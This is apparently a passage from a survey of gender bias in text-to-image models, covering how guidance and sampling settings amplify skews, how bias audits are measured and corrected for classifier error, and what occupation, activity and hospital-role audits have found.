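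*Bias Begets Bias* (2024) provides other evidence that the encoder contributes. It reports gender bias in CLIP's text embeddings of occupations and in how CLIP matches occupations to pictures. Pictures of male medical professionals scored 0.02 higher on average than pictures of female ones with the prompt "doctor", and 0.061 lower with "nurse".

Wu and colleagues also examined the objects around the person. They ran an object detector on the images and used the model's cross-attention, the mechanism that links words in the prompt to regions of the picture, to see which word influenced each region. For example, a prompt for a picnic scene may not mention a basket, but the basket appears in a region linked to the word "picnic". The grass may fill the scene without any such link.

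A single gender word in a prompt affects parts of the picture unrelated to the person's body. Objects that the prompt didn't name appeared at different rates for men and women in all of the datasets, while named objects appeared at similar rates in most of them. The researchers measured the direction of the difference by the share of an object's appearances that came from masculine prompts, adjusted for the number of prompts. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, with prompts from one dataset, this share was 0.11 for "family" and 0.31 for "child", compared with 0.89 for "skateboarder" and 0.91 for "baseball team".

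Images from neutral prompts again resembled those from masculine prompts more than those from feminine ones. Wu and colleagues tested one prompt, about a person looking at falling balloons, with 1,000 seeds. The similarity between the objects in the images was 0.773 for neutral and masculine prompts and 0.733 for neutral and feminine prompts. An extended version of the study, *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025), reports the same pattern and adds more results by dataset. One weakness is the object detector. In a check of 100 images, it rarely detected something that people couldn't see, but it missed "woman" ten times. A detector that works less well on images of one gender would distort the counts.

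### How guidance sharpens a lean

*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the distribution of pictures that guidance aims for when it pushes an image towards the prompt. If $p(x \mid c)$ is the probability of picture $x$ given prompt $c$, and $p(x \mid \varnothing)$ is its probability given the empty prompt, then guidance of strength $w$ aims for:

$$\tilde{p}(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid \varnothing)}\right)^{w-1}$$

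At $w = 1$, the second factor disappears and the model samples from the distribution it learned. At higher values of $w$, pictures that are more likely with the prompt than without it become more probable, and the others become less probable.

A toy calculation shows how guidance could amplify a gender skew. Suppose a model can make only two pictures, one of a man and one of a woman. With the prompt "engineer" and no guidance, it makes the man 70% of the time, and with the empty prompt it makes each half the time. The likelihood ratio of man to woman is 7 to 3. Guidance of $w = 2$ squares this ratio to 49 to 9, which gives about 84% men and 16% women. At the common setting of $w = 7.5$, the same calculation gives 99.8% men.

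Real models can produce many different pictures of men and women, and guidance affects some more than others. Samplers also only approximate the target distribution. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved a simplified case in which the pictures for a prompt form several clusters and the pictures for an empty prompt form one broad cluster. Guidance exaggerated the features that distinguish each cluster from the average. It also concentrated the output around a single picture, the one the sampler makes if it starts from zeros instead of random noise. They proved that this concentration has a limit, and found both effects in large image models. The 99.8% in the toy calculation is therefore not a prediction for any real model, but a skew in the same direction is plausible. If the central picture for "engineer"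 shows a man, concentrating the output around it should increase the share of men.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect directly by generating images of 33 occupations at five guidance strengths with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and a version of FLUX.2. In FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the settings with the most and the fewest women. In the coloured-digit model, about two thirds of the change happened between the two lowest strengths. If text-to-image models behave the same way, lowering guidance from 7.5 to 5 will recover little of the lost balance.

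Guidance doesn't always favour the majority. According to the formula, the outcome depends on how the prompt's gender balance compares with that of the empty prompt. Suppose the empty prompt produces 63% women and "journalist" produces an even split without guidance. At $w = 2$, the toy calculation turns "journalist" into 63% men, because "journalist" produces a smaller share of women than the empty prompt and guidance exaggerates the difference.

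Something similar seems to happen in newer models. Kim and colleagues compared the share of women in images generated at low and high guidance, using 25 occupations and four wordings of each prompt. In FLUX.2, higher guidance tended to reduce the share of women for prompts that started below about 63% women and to increase it for prompts that started above that level. In Stable Diffusion 3, the dividing line was about 61%. As a result, higher guidance in FLUX.2 increased the majority gender's share for 96.2% of the prompts about jobs held mostly by men in the United States, but for only 39.6% of the prompts about jobs held mostly by women.

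Kim and colleagues then shifted the embedding of the empty prompt towards "male". The dividing line moved to 50% in FLUX.2 and 52% in Stable Diffusion 3, and the difference between male and female amplification shrank. This is better causal evidence than a comparison of stages, because only one component changed. The result is also strange, because web data contains more men than women. The researchers suggest that the developers may have rebalanced the data or the training objective. If so, an attempt to include more women made guidance favour men. They can't check this, because neither model's training data is public. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION, the dividing line was on the male side of 50%.

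These results may seem to conflict with the finding of Seshadri and colleagues that Stable Diffusion hardly amplifies bias when it receives its own training captions. One possible explanation is that long captions contain many clues to gender, so guidance could make the images for each caption much more uniform while barely changing the overall share of men. Suppose that, without guidance, 70% of an occupation's captions each produce 90% men and the other 30% each produce 90% women, so that 66% of the people overall are men. If guidance squares the ratio of men to women for each caption, almost every caption produces a single gender, but the overall share of men rises only to about 70%. With a single short, neutral prompt that starts at 66% men, the same squaring would raise the share to 79%.

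### The number of sampling steps

The number of steps the sampler takes also affects the result. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of denoising steps from 6 to 250. They used a multimodal language model to classify perceived gender. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, about a quarter of what it was. A score that predicts how much people will like an image stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising.

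Roos and colleagues suggest that a sampler with few steps makes larger numerical errors in the early steps, which occasionally push an image away from the most common outcome. Later steps correct the visible flaws but keep the unusual content. The researchers argue that the output with very many steps is closest to what the model has learned, so a low step count would hide some of its bias. This is reasonable for sampling without guidance, but with guidance even a perfectly accurate sampler would not reproduce the proportions in the data.

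Researchers tested guidance on small models that they had trained on data with a precisely known skew. One dataset paired handwritten digits with background colours. Another contained faces, with women in 95% of the pictures labelled "young" and men in 95% of those labelled "old". With weak guidance and few sampling steps, the models' output could be less skewed than their training data, but with strong guidance it was more skewed. The same trained model can therefore appear to reduce bias or amplify it, depending on settings that some audits don't report.

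Some samplers add a little fresh noise at each step, and the amount can also affect the skew. In the digit model, it mattered during a middle stretch of the process but made almost no difference at the very start or near the end. Roos and colleagues think that the sampler settles the biased feature during this middle stretch, and that fresh noise is more likely to move an image from the rare outcome to the common one than the other way. This hypothesis is about coloured digits, but it broadly fits Chakraborty and colleagues' finding that the requested gender becomes recognisable early in denoising.

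Changing the number of steps is a poor remedy for users, since even the most balanced setting for "lawyer" produced about 19 men for every woman. The step count matters more for researchers, because two audits of the same model can differ by several points if one uses 10 steps and the other uses 100.

### "A religious place"

The clearest example of sampling strengthening a religious bias is from the small version of GLIDE that Nichol and colleagues trained without pictures of people. When they prompted it for "a religious place", it tended to generate buildings that looked like churches. Images generated with a guidance scale of 3.0 leaned further towards churches than images generated from the same seeds without guidance.

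Because the seeds and the trained model were the same, the difference must come from guidance. However, the evidence is two small grids of sample images, and the researchers didn't count the churches, mosques, temples or synagogues in them. The grids show a tendency in one small model from 2021, but not how strong that tendency is.

The formula for guidance suggests a possible cause of the drift towards churches. Suppose that churches outnumber mosques by three to one both among pictures for "a religious place" and among pictures for the empty prompt. Guidance would then leave the ratio unchanged, because the prompt doesn't favour churches any more than the data as a whole does. If the ratio for the empty prompt is only two to one, guidance of 3.0 raises three to one to almost seven to one. The drift may therefore mean that the model associates the general idea of a religious place with churches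 even more strongly than their overall numbers would suggest. Concentration around a single typical picture, as in the analysis by Pfrommer and colleagues, could have the same result.

Filtering the training data may have contributed. Nichol and colleagues tried to remove hate symbols with a classifier trained on two that are common in the United States, the swastika and the Confederate flag. The swastika is also a sacred symbol for Hindus, Buddhists and Jains, and often appears on temples. The classifier could have removed some temple pictures, but the effect was probably small, because the researchers found no further examples of either symbol when they searched the data to improve the classifier.

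Religion also involves more than two groups, unlike the gender experiments. Kim and colleagues looked at four racial groups in Stable Diffusion 3 and found that stronger guidance sometimes increased the majority's share, sometimes reduced it, and sometimes increased the shares of two groups at once. Guidance could affect the shares of different places of worship just as irregularly, so the GLIDE result doesn't establish that guidance will favour churches in other models or with other prompts.

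## How gender bias in generated images is measured

Researchers who audit a model for gender bias give it neutral prompts and generate many images for each. They discard the images that show no identifiable person, label the perceived gender in the rest, compute a score and compare it with a reference distribution. Their choices at these steps can change the result by more than the difference between two models.

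### Prompts, images and exclusions

In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) first audited three models by hand so that they could test automated audits. They collected words from earlier studies, removed gendered ones such as "actress" and kept 100: 40 professions, 30 personality traits, and 10 each of activities, objects and places. A typical prompt was "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer", where "one real" discourages groups and stick figures. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 each made 20 images per prompt, or 6,000 in all.

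A model's bias score depends on the mix of prompts. On a scale from 0 (equal numbers of men and women for each prompt) to 1 (only one gender for each prompt), Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.752 overall and 0.907 for professions alone.

The wording of a prompt also affects the measured gender split. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label about 2,000 Stable Diffusion portraits from four neutral prompts. Women made up 54.8% of the images for "A photo with the face of a person", but 18.6% when "an individual" replaced "a person". Balestri later found similar shifts in commercial generators. An audit with a single prompt template can't separate the model's general tendencies from the effect of that template, so it is safer to use several and report the results for each.

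Two annotators sorted the 6,000 images into male, female, unusable and other. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, 12.48% of the images were unusable because they showed several people, nobody, or someone with a hidden or blurred face. The rate was 7% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 18.3% for Stable Diffusion XL.

Discarding unusable images, such as those with hidden faces, can skew the count. If a model tends to show men absorbed in their work and women posing for the camera, as Chakraborty and colleagues found, rejecting hidden faces may remove more men than women. If an audit reports how many images it rejected, readers can work out the possible effect. For example, if 10 of 100 images are unusable and 15 of the others show women, women appear in 15% to 25% of the full set.

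### Scores and reference distributions

Suppose a model produces 15 women and 85 men for "a photo of a CEO". The simplest score is the difference in shares. Writing $n_m$ for the number of men and $n_f$ for the number of women, Lyu and colleagues calculate:

$$\frac{n_m - n_f}{n_m + n_f} = \frac{85 - 15}{100} = 0.70$$

A prompt's score is positive if its images show more men and negative if they show more women. A model's overall score is the average of the absolute scores across all prompts, so that opposite skews don't cancel out. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 53% men overall from an existing set of occupation prompts. The total was close to even only because prompts that favoured men offset prompts that favoured women.

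Dropping the sign creates a different problem, because random variation can only raise the average. A model that drew men and women with equal probability would rarely produce exactly 10 of each in 20 images, so its average score would be about 0.18 rather than 0.

Two other common scores come from information theory. Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026), in *T2I-BiasBench*, include both in a benchmark of 13 metrics. If $p_j$ is the share of group $j$ among $k$ groups, the normalised entropy is:

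$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

It is 1 when all groups are equally common and 0 when only one appears. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the shares are from a reference distribution with shares $q_j$:

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log_2 \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The score is 0 when the two distributions match. The benchmark always uses equal shares as the reference, but the formula also works with workforce figures. The next table applies these scores to the CEO example, with a hypothetical workforce in which 30% of CEOs are women.

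| Score | 15 women, 85 men | 50 women, 50 men |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in shares, without the sign | 0.70 | 0 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.61 | 1 |
| Divergence from an even split | 0.39 | 0 |
| Divergence from the workforce | 0.09 | 0.13 |

With two groups, the divergence from an even split is always 1 minus the entropy, so reporting both adds no information. The last row shows how much the choice of reference matters. The model's 15% is 35 percentage points from an even split but only 15 points from the workforce share. An evenly split set would be 20 points from the workforce share, so the male-dominated set scores better by that standard.

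Sampling error also limits what the count can show. For a share of 15% among 100 images, the usual 95% margin is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

The model's true rate is therefore probably between 8% and 22%, a range that excludes both 30% and 50%. If the researchers had made only 20 images and found three women, the share would be the same, but the margin would be about 16 points, too wide for them to be confident that the model differed from the workforce.

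Most researchers compare the gender counts in generated images with an even split. Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogue 38 procedures for measuring gender bias in *Context Matters*, drawn from papers published at leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 28 rely on predicted gender, and only four of the 28 compare the result with real-world proportions. Smith and colleagues cite one audit that makes this comparison, by Naik and Nushi, in which 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures. Using workforce figures also requires choosing a country and year, and US figures are an odd standard for a model used worldwide.

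### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

The calculations so far assume correct labels. Suppose instead that a classifier recognises 80% of the women and mislabels 5% of the men as women. If 30% of the people in the images are women, the classifier will report:

$$0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.275$$

The measured share is 27.5%, because the classifier loses six women in every 100 images and gains only 3.5 men. More generally, let $p$ be the true share of women, $m$ the measured share, $a$ the proportion of women labelled as women, and $b$ the proportion of men labelled as women. Then $m = pa + (1-p)b$, and solving for $p$ gives the correction that Teo and colleagues use:

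$$p = \frac{m - b}{a - b} = \frac{0.275 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.30$$

The same classifier can also overstate the share of women. When women are rare, it mislabels more men as women than women as men, because there are so many more men. With these error rates, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true share of women is 20%. If this classifier had produced the 15% in the CEO example, the corrected share would be 13.3%. The correction also divides the margin of error by $a - b$, which increases it from 7 percentage points to about 9.

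Teo and colleagues tested the correction on hand-labelled images. In one test, 64.2% of the images from StyleGAN2, a face generator that takes no prompt, showed women. A classifier with 97% average accuracy measured 61.0%, which the correction raised to 63.8%. A less accurate classifier measured 53.2%, which the correction raised to 63.6%. For Stable Diffusion's portraits of "an individual", the true share of women was 18.6%. CLIP measured 20.3%, and the correction lowered this to 18.7%.

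Teo and colleagues report a CLIP error of 9.14% relative to the true share. The absolute error is 1.7 percentage points, much less than the sampling error in most audits. Correcting for classifier error matters more when researchers claim small improvements. Teo and colleagues cite papers on fairer image generators that report relative gains of 0.32% to 2.35%, which are smaller than the 4.98% measurement error of a good classifier.

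The correction only works if $a$ and $b$ are right for the images in the audit. Teo and colleagues estimated them for CLIP on photographs of celebrities, where it recognised 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men. On Lyu and colleagues' hand-labelled images, which include more varied scenes, CLIP recognised 90.2% of women and 97.5% of men. If 30% of the people in such images were women, CLIP would label 28.8% of them as women. A correction based on the celebrity photographs would change this to 27.1%, which is further from the true 30%.

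A safer approach is to label a random sample of the audit's own images by hand and estimate the error rates from those. The sample has to contain enough images of women. With 100 such images and a true recognition rate of 80%, the estimate of $a$ would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If only 15% of the images show women, finding 100 requires labelling almost 700 images.

### Comparing the labelling tools

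Lyu and colleagues used their 6,000 images to compare seven automated tools. FairFace and MiVOLO are trained to estimate age and gender, and Face++ is a commercial face-analysis service. BLIP-2 answers questions about pictures, in this case whether the person looks male or female. Plain CLIP checks whether a picture is closer to "a photo of a male" or "a photo of a female".

The other two tools add filters to CLIP. CLIP-Prob applies the face check and 90% confidence cut-off from Seshadri and colleagues' work on amplification. CLIP-Uncertain rejects images that look more like an object than a person and adds a third option, "a person with an uncertain gender".

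The last column of the next table gives each tool's largest error in any of the three models' overall scores, as a percentage of the score from the human labels. A plus sign means the tool overestimated the bias. Lyu and colleagues built the new tool in the last row after seeing the other results.

| Tool | Unusable images rejected | Usable images kept | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly | Largest error in a model's score |
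|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 100% | 97.5% | 90.2% | −8.8% |
| CLIP-Prob | 98.1% | 19.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% | +27.0% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 45.1% | 66.2% | 96.5% | 37.4% | +13.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 38.3% | 63.7% | 98.8% | 88.3% | +5.9% |
| Face++ | 71.2% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 77.1% | −5.9% |
| MiVOLO | 15.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 81.4% | −2.9% |
| FairFace | 71.6% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 88.3% | −5.6% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 82.9% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 92.4% | −1.2% |

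Every tool labelled men more accurately than women. A tool's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it measures bias. CLIP-Prob was the most accurate on the images it kept, but its bias estimates had the largest error because it discarded four fifths of the usable images. Dreamlike ranked second for bias under CLIP-Prob but last under the human labels.

Part of the exaggeration probably comes from the unsigned score. CLIP-Prob left only three or four usable images per prompt, and with four images even a perfectly balanced model scores about 0.38 by chance, compared with 0.18 with 20. Seshadri and colleagues had 500 images per prompt, so this problem would hardly affect their results. They also applied the same filter to the training and generated images, which should cancel some of any remaining distortion.

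A tool's overall score can be accurate even when its scores for individual prompts are not, because mistakes on different prompts can offset each other. Among the seven existing tools, MiVOLO had the overall scores closest to the human ones, but FairFace was more accurate on individual prompts. On Stable Diffusion XL, FairFace's average error per prompt score was 0.092, compared with 0.158 for MiVOLO. FairFace therefore looks like the better choice for an audit that reports results by occupation. Lyu and colleagues stress that CLIP's error was up to seven times FairFace's, but that ratio comes from Stable Diffusion 3 alone. On Dreamlike, CLIP was slightly more accurate than FairFace.

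CLIP-Enhance uses a face detector to reject images without a clear face and CLIP to label the rest. It also rejects an image if the second-largest person takes up more than half the area of the largest, and crops the picture around the main person. Its scores were within 1.23% of human scores for all three models. Because Lyu and colleagues designed it after studying errors on these same images, its advantage over other methods may be smaller on new images.

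Human raters remain the standard for judging the tools, but they are expensive, so Lyu and colleagues kept their word list short. Human labels also depend on the raters' ideas of what men and women look like, and raters who share those ideas can agree closely and still be wrong.

### When masks make a model look fair

The T2I-BiasBench results show that a score can mislead even when its formula is correct. Jaiswal and colleagues gave four models the prompt "A doctor performing surgery in a hospital". ChatGPT-5 wrote a caption for every image, and a program searched the captions for words that indicate gender. The researchers averaged three numbers: the difference between the shares of men and women, 1 minus the entropy, and a score for stereotyped words in the captions. The resulting score runs from 0 (fair) to 1 (as biased as possible).

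Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.06, the lowest of any model on any prompt. The captions identified men in 24% of its images, women in about 34%, and no gender in 42%, because surgical masks and gowns covered too much of the person. The true share of men could be anywhere from 24% to 66%, depending on how many of the surgeons with no identified gender were men, but the score would be the same.

Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that hidden faces produced the low score, but also describe the effect as a newly identified way to mitigate bias. The result doesn't show that the model generates men and women more evenly when they wear masks. The benchmark's groups include "unknown" alongside male and female, so hidden faces can make the output look more diverse.

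The masks also affect the overall ranking. Averaged over five prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes first with 0.37. Without the surgery prompt, it falls to third with 0.45, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 0.33 and a small open model called Koala Lightning with 0.41. Two of the remaining four prompts are for images of animals or insects and have nothing to do with gender.

On the surgery prompt, all of Gemini's surgeons were women, which gave it the worst possible score of 1.00. Koala Lightning, with 91% men, scored 0.76. The score doesn't show that the two models lean in opposite directions because it has no sign, and Jaiswal and colleagues recommend adding one. Gemini made only 15 images for this prompt. A model that drew men 18% of the time would produce only women in about one of every 20 sets of 15 images.

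The benchmark's "bias amplification" score adds up each group's distance from an equal share. The formula doesn't use the training data, although Jaiswal and colleagues interpret values above 1 as evidence that a model amplifies bias beyond that data. They also report a score of 0 for Gemini's all-female images of surgeons, but under their formula a set with only one gender gets the maximum score.

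### Looking for biases that nobody listed

An audit with a fixed list of prompts and attributes can find only the biases its designers thought of. *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to suggest how the images for each prompt might be biased. For "a philosopher", it might suggest gender, culture and facial expression. GPT-3.5 then writes variants of the prompt, such as "a female philosopher" and "a male philosopher", and the image model generates 48 images for each variant and for the original.

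A second model answers questions about the pictures, and a program counts the concepts in its answers. If $w_i$ is the count for concept $i$ in the original set and $w'_i$ the count in an alternative set, their similarity is:

$$\text{CAS} = \frac{\sum_i \min(w_i, w'_i)}{\sum_i \max(w_i, w'_i)}$$

Suppose the original set for "a programmer" yields 36 answers of "man", 12 of "woman" and 24 of "glasses". The male version yields 48 of "man" and 24 of "glasses", and the female version 48 of "woman" and 12 of "glasses". The original set's similarity to the male version is 60/84, or 0.71, and to the female version 24/108, or 0.22. *TIBET* measures bias by how much these similarities vary, using their mean absolute deviation divided by its largest possible value. With two alternatives, this equals the gap between the two similarities, here 0.49. The "glasses" answers also affect the result, so it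 doesn't measure only how often men and women appear.

Chinchure and colleagues checked the method against human judgement. Raters agreed with 90% of the biases that the language model suggested. The model found 87% of the social biases, such as gender and age, that raters identified, but only 54% when their list included other patterns. The bias scores correlated with human ratings at 0.51, so they are useful for deciding what to examine more closely but too rough for comparing similar models. A version that compared CLIP embeddings instead of concepts had a correlation of only 0.07.

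*OpenBias* (D'Incà and colleagues, 2024) also starts with a language model, which reads a set of captions and proposes possible biases. The image model under test then generates pictures, and a third model answers questions about them to measure whether each proposed bias occurs and how strong it is. Its results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2 and XL agreed with human judgement and with methods that use fixed lists. *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) later extended the idea to explain how individual words in a prompt influence a bias.

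These methods can still miss biases that the language model does not propose. *MineTheGap* (2025) describes a test with the caption "A lioness walking in tall grass", for which *OpenBias* covered only things such as the animal, its colour and the height of the grass. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports that *OpenBias* detected 31.1% of the biases in a test set, compared with 91.6% for the paper's own method. That comparison favours the newer method because the test includes details, such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, that *OpenBias* was not designed to detect.

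Plitsis and colleagues search for the prompts themselves. A language model writes a prompt one word or word fragment at a time, under instructions not to mention gender. At each step, the search keeps the partial prompts that read naturally and push the image model towards the chosen gender. To estimate the second quality without finishing every image, simple classifiers read gender from the image model's internal activations. If $s$ is the prompt and $g$ the chosen gender, the search looks for the highest value of:

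$$\log P(s) + \lambda \log P(g \mid s)$$

The first term rewards natural wording, the second rewards skewed images, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After removing prompts that revealed the gender, the researchers compared 100 prompts from each source, with 10 images per prompt. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce bias.

| Source of the prompts | Men, original model | Men, fine-tuned model |
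|---|---|---|
| Existing occupation prompts | 53% | 49% |
| Language model, no aim to skew | 69% | 59% |
| Language model told to hint at men | 85% | 73% |
| Automated search for men | 91% | 76% |

The fine-tuned model looks balanced on the existing prompts but not on the more detailed ones, so a good result on a standard list is weak evidence of balance on detailed prompts. In other tests, 58% of the images of an "artist" showed a man, compared with 79% for an artist "focusing intently". When the artist was "ethereally beautiful", 84% of the images showed a woman.

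A plain instruction to hint at men produces most of the skew towards men in the table, even without the search. The search helped more with women in the original model, where it raised their share to 66%, compared with 46% for instructions alone. In the fine-tuned model, the search produced only 42% women, fewer than the existing prompts did.

Some of the prompts are also less neutral than the method intends. One published example describes a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being", and another gives an engineer a red dress and a pearl. A model that draws a woman for these prompts is following them. Because the search looks for extreme cases, its percentages show how far a model can lean toward one gender and don't estimate what ordinary users will see.

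### What binary labels leave out

Lyu and colleagues limited their bias scores to male and female because all seven tools they tested were built to choose between those two labels. They acknowledge that this leaves out non-binary people, but it also hides ambiguity. A model that drew 100 androgynous faces could score as perfectly balanced or completely skewed, depending on how the classifier labeled faces near the boundary between male and female.

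Researchers can add an "unclear" category, as long as they report it separately and don't count it as evidence of balance. A "non-binary" category is harder to justify because non-binary people have no typical appearance. A classifier would have to learn a stereotype from its training labels, and models that reproduced it would then score better in the audit.

Gender bias can also be measured without labels, by comparing embeddings. Three of the procedures that Luna and colleagues catalogue do this, and Wu and colleagues did it with "person", "man" and "woman" images. This method can detect differences in clothing, objects and setting that counting men and women misses. But the comparison still starts from two gender words, and the models that produce the embeddings have their own biases.

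### Different uses, different measurements

A single score also ignores how people use the images. Luna and colleagues argue that the same skew can matter more in some uses than in others, and they organise audits around the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. The Act bans some uses, so they leave those out and write a profile for each of the other three levels.

| Risk level | Example | Recommended audit |
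|---|---|---|
| High | Police sketches of suspects | Gender counts, embedding comparisons and tests of practical effects, repeated with different seeds and wordings |
| Limited | Public health campaigns and media | Gender counts first, then tests for stereotypes, sexualised images and ignored instructions |
| Minimal | Classroom illustrations and games | Gender counts for relevant prompts, with further tests if needed |

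Each profile is a card that records where people will use the model, how bias might appear, which harms could follow and how to test for them. The harms fall into five groups: unequal representation, stereotyping, degrading depictions, worse performance for one gender, and effects on people's opportunities. For a police sketch, the auditor would check whether the prompt "a person who robbed me" nearly always produces a man, and whether the model produces a woman when a witness says the robber was a woman. Counting the men and women generated from neutral prompts covers only the first check.

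Luna and colleagues' framework is a good alternative to certifying a model for every purpose with one number, but the legal risk levels are an imperfect guide to harm. Classroom pictures count as minimal risk, although they may shape many children's ideas about jobs. Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment with image searches suggests that such effects are possible. The cards also set no pass marks, so two auditors could follow the same card and disagree about whether the model is acceptable. Luna and colleagues have not yet tested the framework in a complete audit, but they propose trying it with developers, auditors and policymakers.

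## What audits of gender in generated images have found

The best-known early audits examined images of workers. Luccioni and colleagues studied images of about 150 occupations from DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, and found that men and white people dominated. They compared how the images varied across professions with how the images varied when the prompt named different genders or ethnicities.

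In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make 100 images for each of ten occupations. Many occupations with a moderate gender imbalance in the US workforce had an extreme one in the images. The researchers identified gender by comparing each image's CLIP embedding with the average embeddings for photographs of men and women, so CLIP's associations may have influenced both the pictures and the labels.

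For Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), reporters labelled 5,100 Stable Diffusion images by eye, 300 for each of 14 jobs and three words related to crime. Women made up about 3% of the judges in the images, compared with 34% of real US judges. The sampling error for the 3% figure is only about 2 points.

### Everyday activities, places and objects

Most audits have tested only occupations. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) also covers everyday life, using 3,217 neutral prompts about 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. American crowdworkers supplied the activities by listing things they had recently done. Each prompt had five versions, beginning with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague".

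Two FLUX models and three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 made 40 images for each version of each prompt, about 3.2 million in total. A program cropped the images around each person, and a multimodal language model labelled the person's gender. Cropping removed most of the background, so a kitchen or a garage was less likely to affect the label. The researchers removed images with no identifiable gender or with both men and women, and dropped a prompt from a model's results if fewer than 100 of its 200 images were usable. That left 2,293,295 images.

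The next table gives the share of women in some of the most skewed groups of prompts, averaged over the five models.

| Prompts about | More women | More men |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | Football 2%, cars 8%, computer games 9% |
| Household tasks | Laundry 68%, dishes 66%, making beds 65% | Outdoor work 5%, mowing the lawn 15% |
| Work and money | Teaching 63%, working with animals 62% | Money 24%, regular work 34% |
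| Places | Schools 68%, childcare 60% | Places for cars 7%, industrial workplaces 9% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | Installation 0%, construction 1% |

In images of household work, women are a modest majority of those cleaning indoors, while men do nearly all the outdoor work. Care and technical work divide more sharply by gender, especially as paid jobs. The prompts about money include general ones, such as worrying about money and time, so the models associate men with finances even when no job is involved.

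Occupation prompts are an extreme case because most of them produce almost only men. Few object prompts produce only one gender, and the share of women across objects forms a rough bell curve around 40%. The figures for surgeons and engineers that dominate this literature therefore overstate how skewed generated images of people typically are.

Girrbach and colleagues could show amplification only for occupations, where they had workforce statistics. They suspect it in the other categories too, but for household tasks their main comparison is a 1989 study of who does which chores. The images also sometimes reverse the real majority. About 40% of US dentists are women, yet in three of the five models at least 70% of the generated dentists were women. One possible reason is that training images with captions about dental work often show hygienists and assistants, more than 90% of whom are women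 in the United States.

Larger models were not clearly less biased than smaller ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX Schnell, the fast version of FLUX, both showed more men doing household chores that the other models showed mainly women doing.

### Hospital staff and other professions

Vandewiele and colleagues generated the portraits of surgeons and nurses as part of a larger test of five hospital roles. They also tried adding "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral" before "portrait". The next table gives the number of men in 100 images for a plain "portrait" and for a "beautiful portrait".

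| Role | FLUX.1-dev | HiDream-I1 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | HunyuanImage 2.1 | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 17 → 5 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 90 | 98 → 75 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Cardiologist | 90 → 43 | 99 → 73 | 97 → 79 | 99 → 65 | 100 → 94 | 100 → 100 |
| Hospital director | 20 → 2 | 72 → 15 | 84 → 74 | 99 → 50 | 97 → 72 | 100 → 100 |
| Paramedic | 4 → 0 | 100 → 66 | 82 → 20 | 79 → 21 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 67 |
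| Nurse | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

None of the 3,000 nurses was a man, whatever the adjective. For the other roles, "beautiful" reduced the number of men in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and role. In the remaining six, all 100 images showed men with either wording. The adjective grammatically describes the portrait, but the models seem to apply it to the person.

Vandewiele and colleagues also conclude that "corporate" tends to produce men, but their counts support this less well. Compared with a plain portrait, "corporate" increased the number of men in seven combinations, reduced it in ten and made no difference in seven. The effect is strong in FLUX.1-dev, where male surgeons rose from 17 to 67, but in HiDream-I1, male hospital directors fell from 72 to 25.

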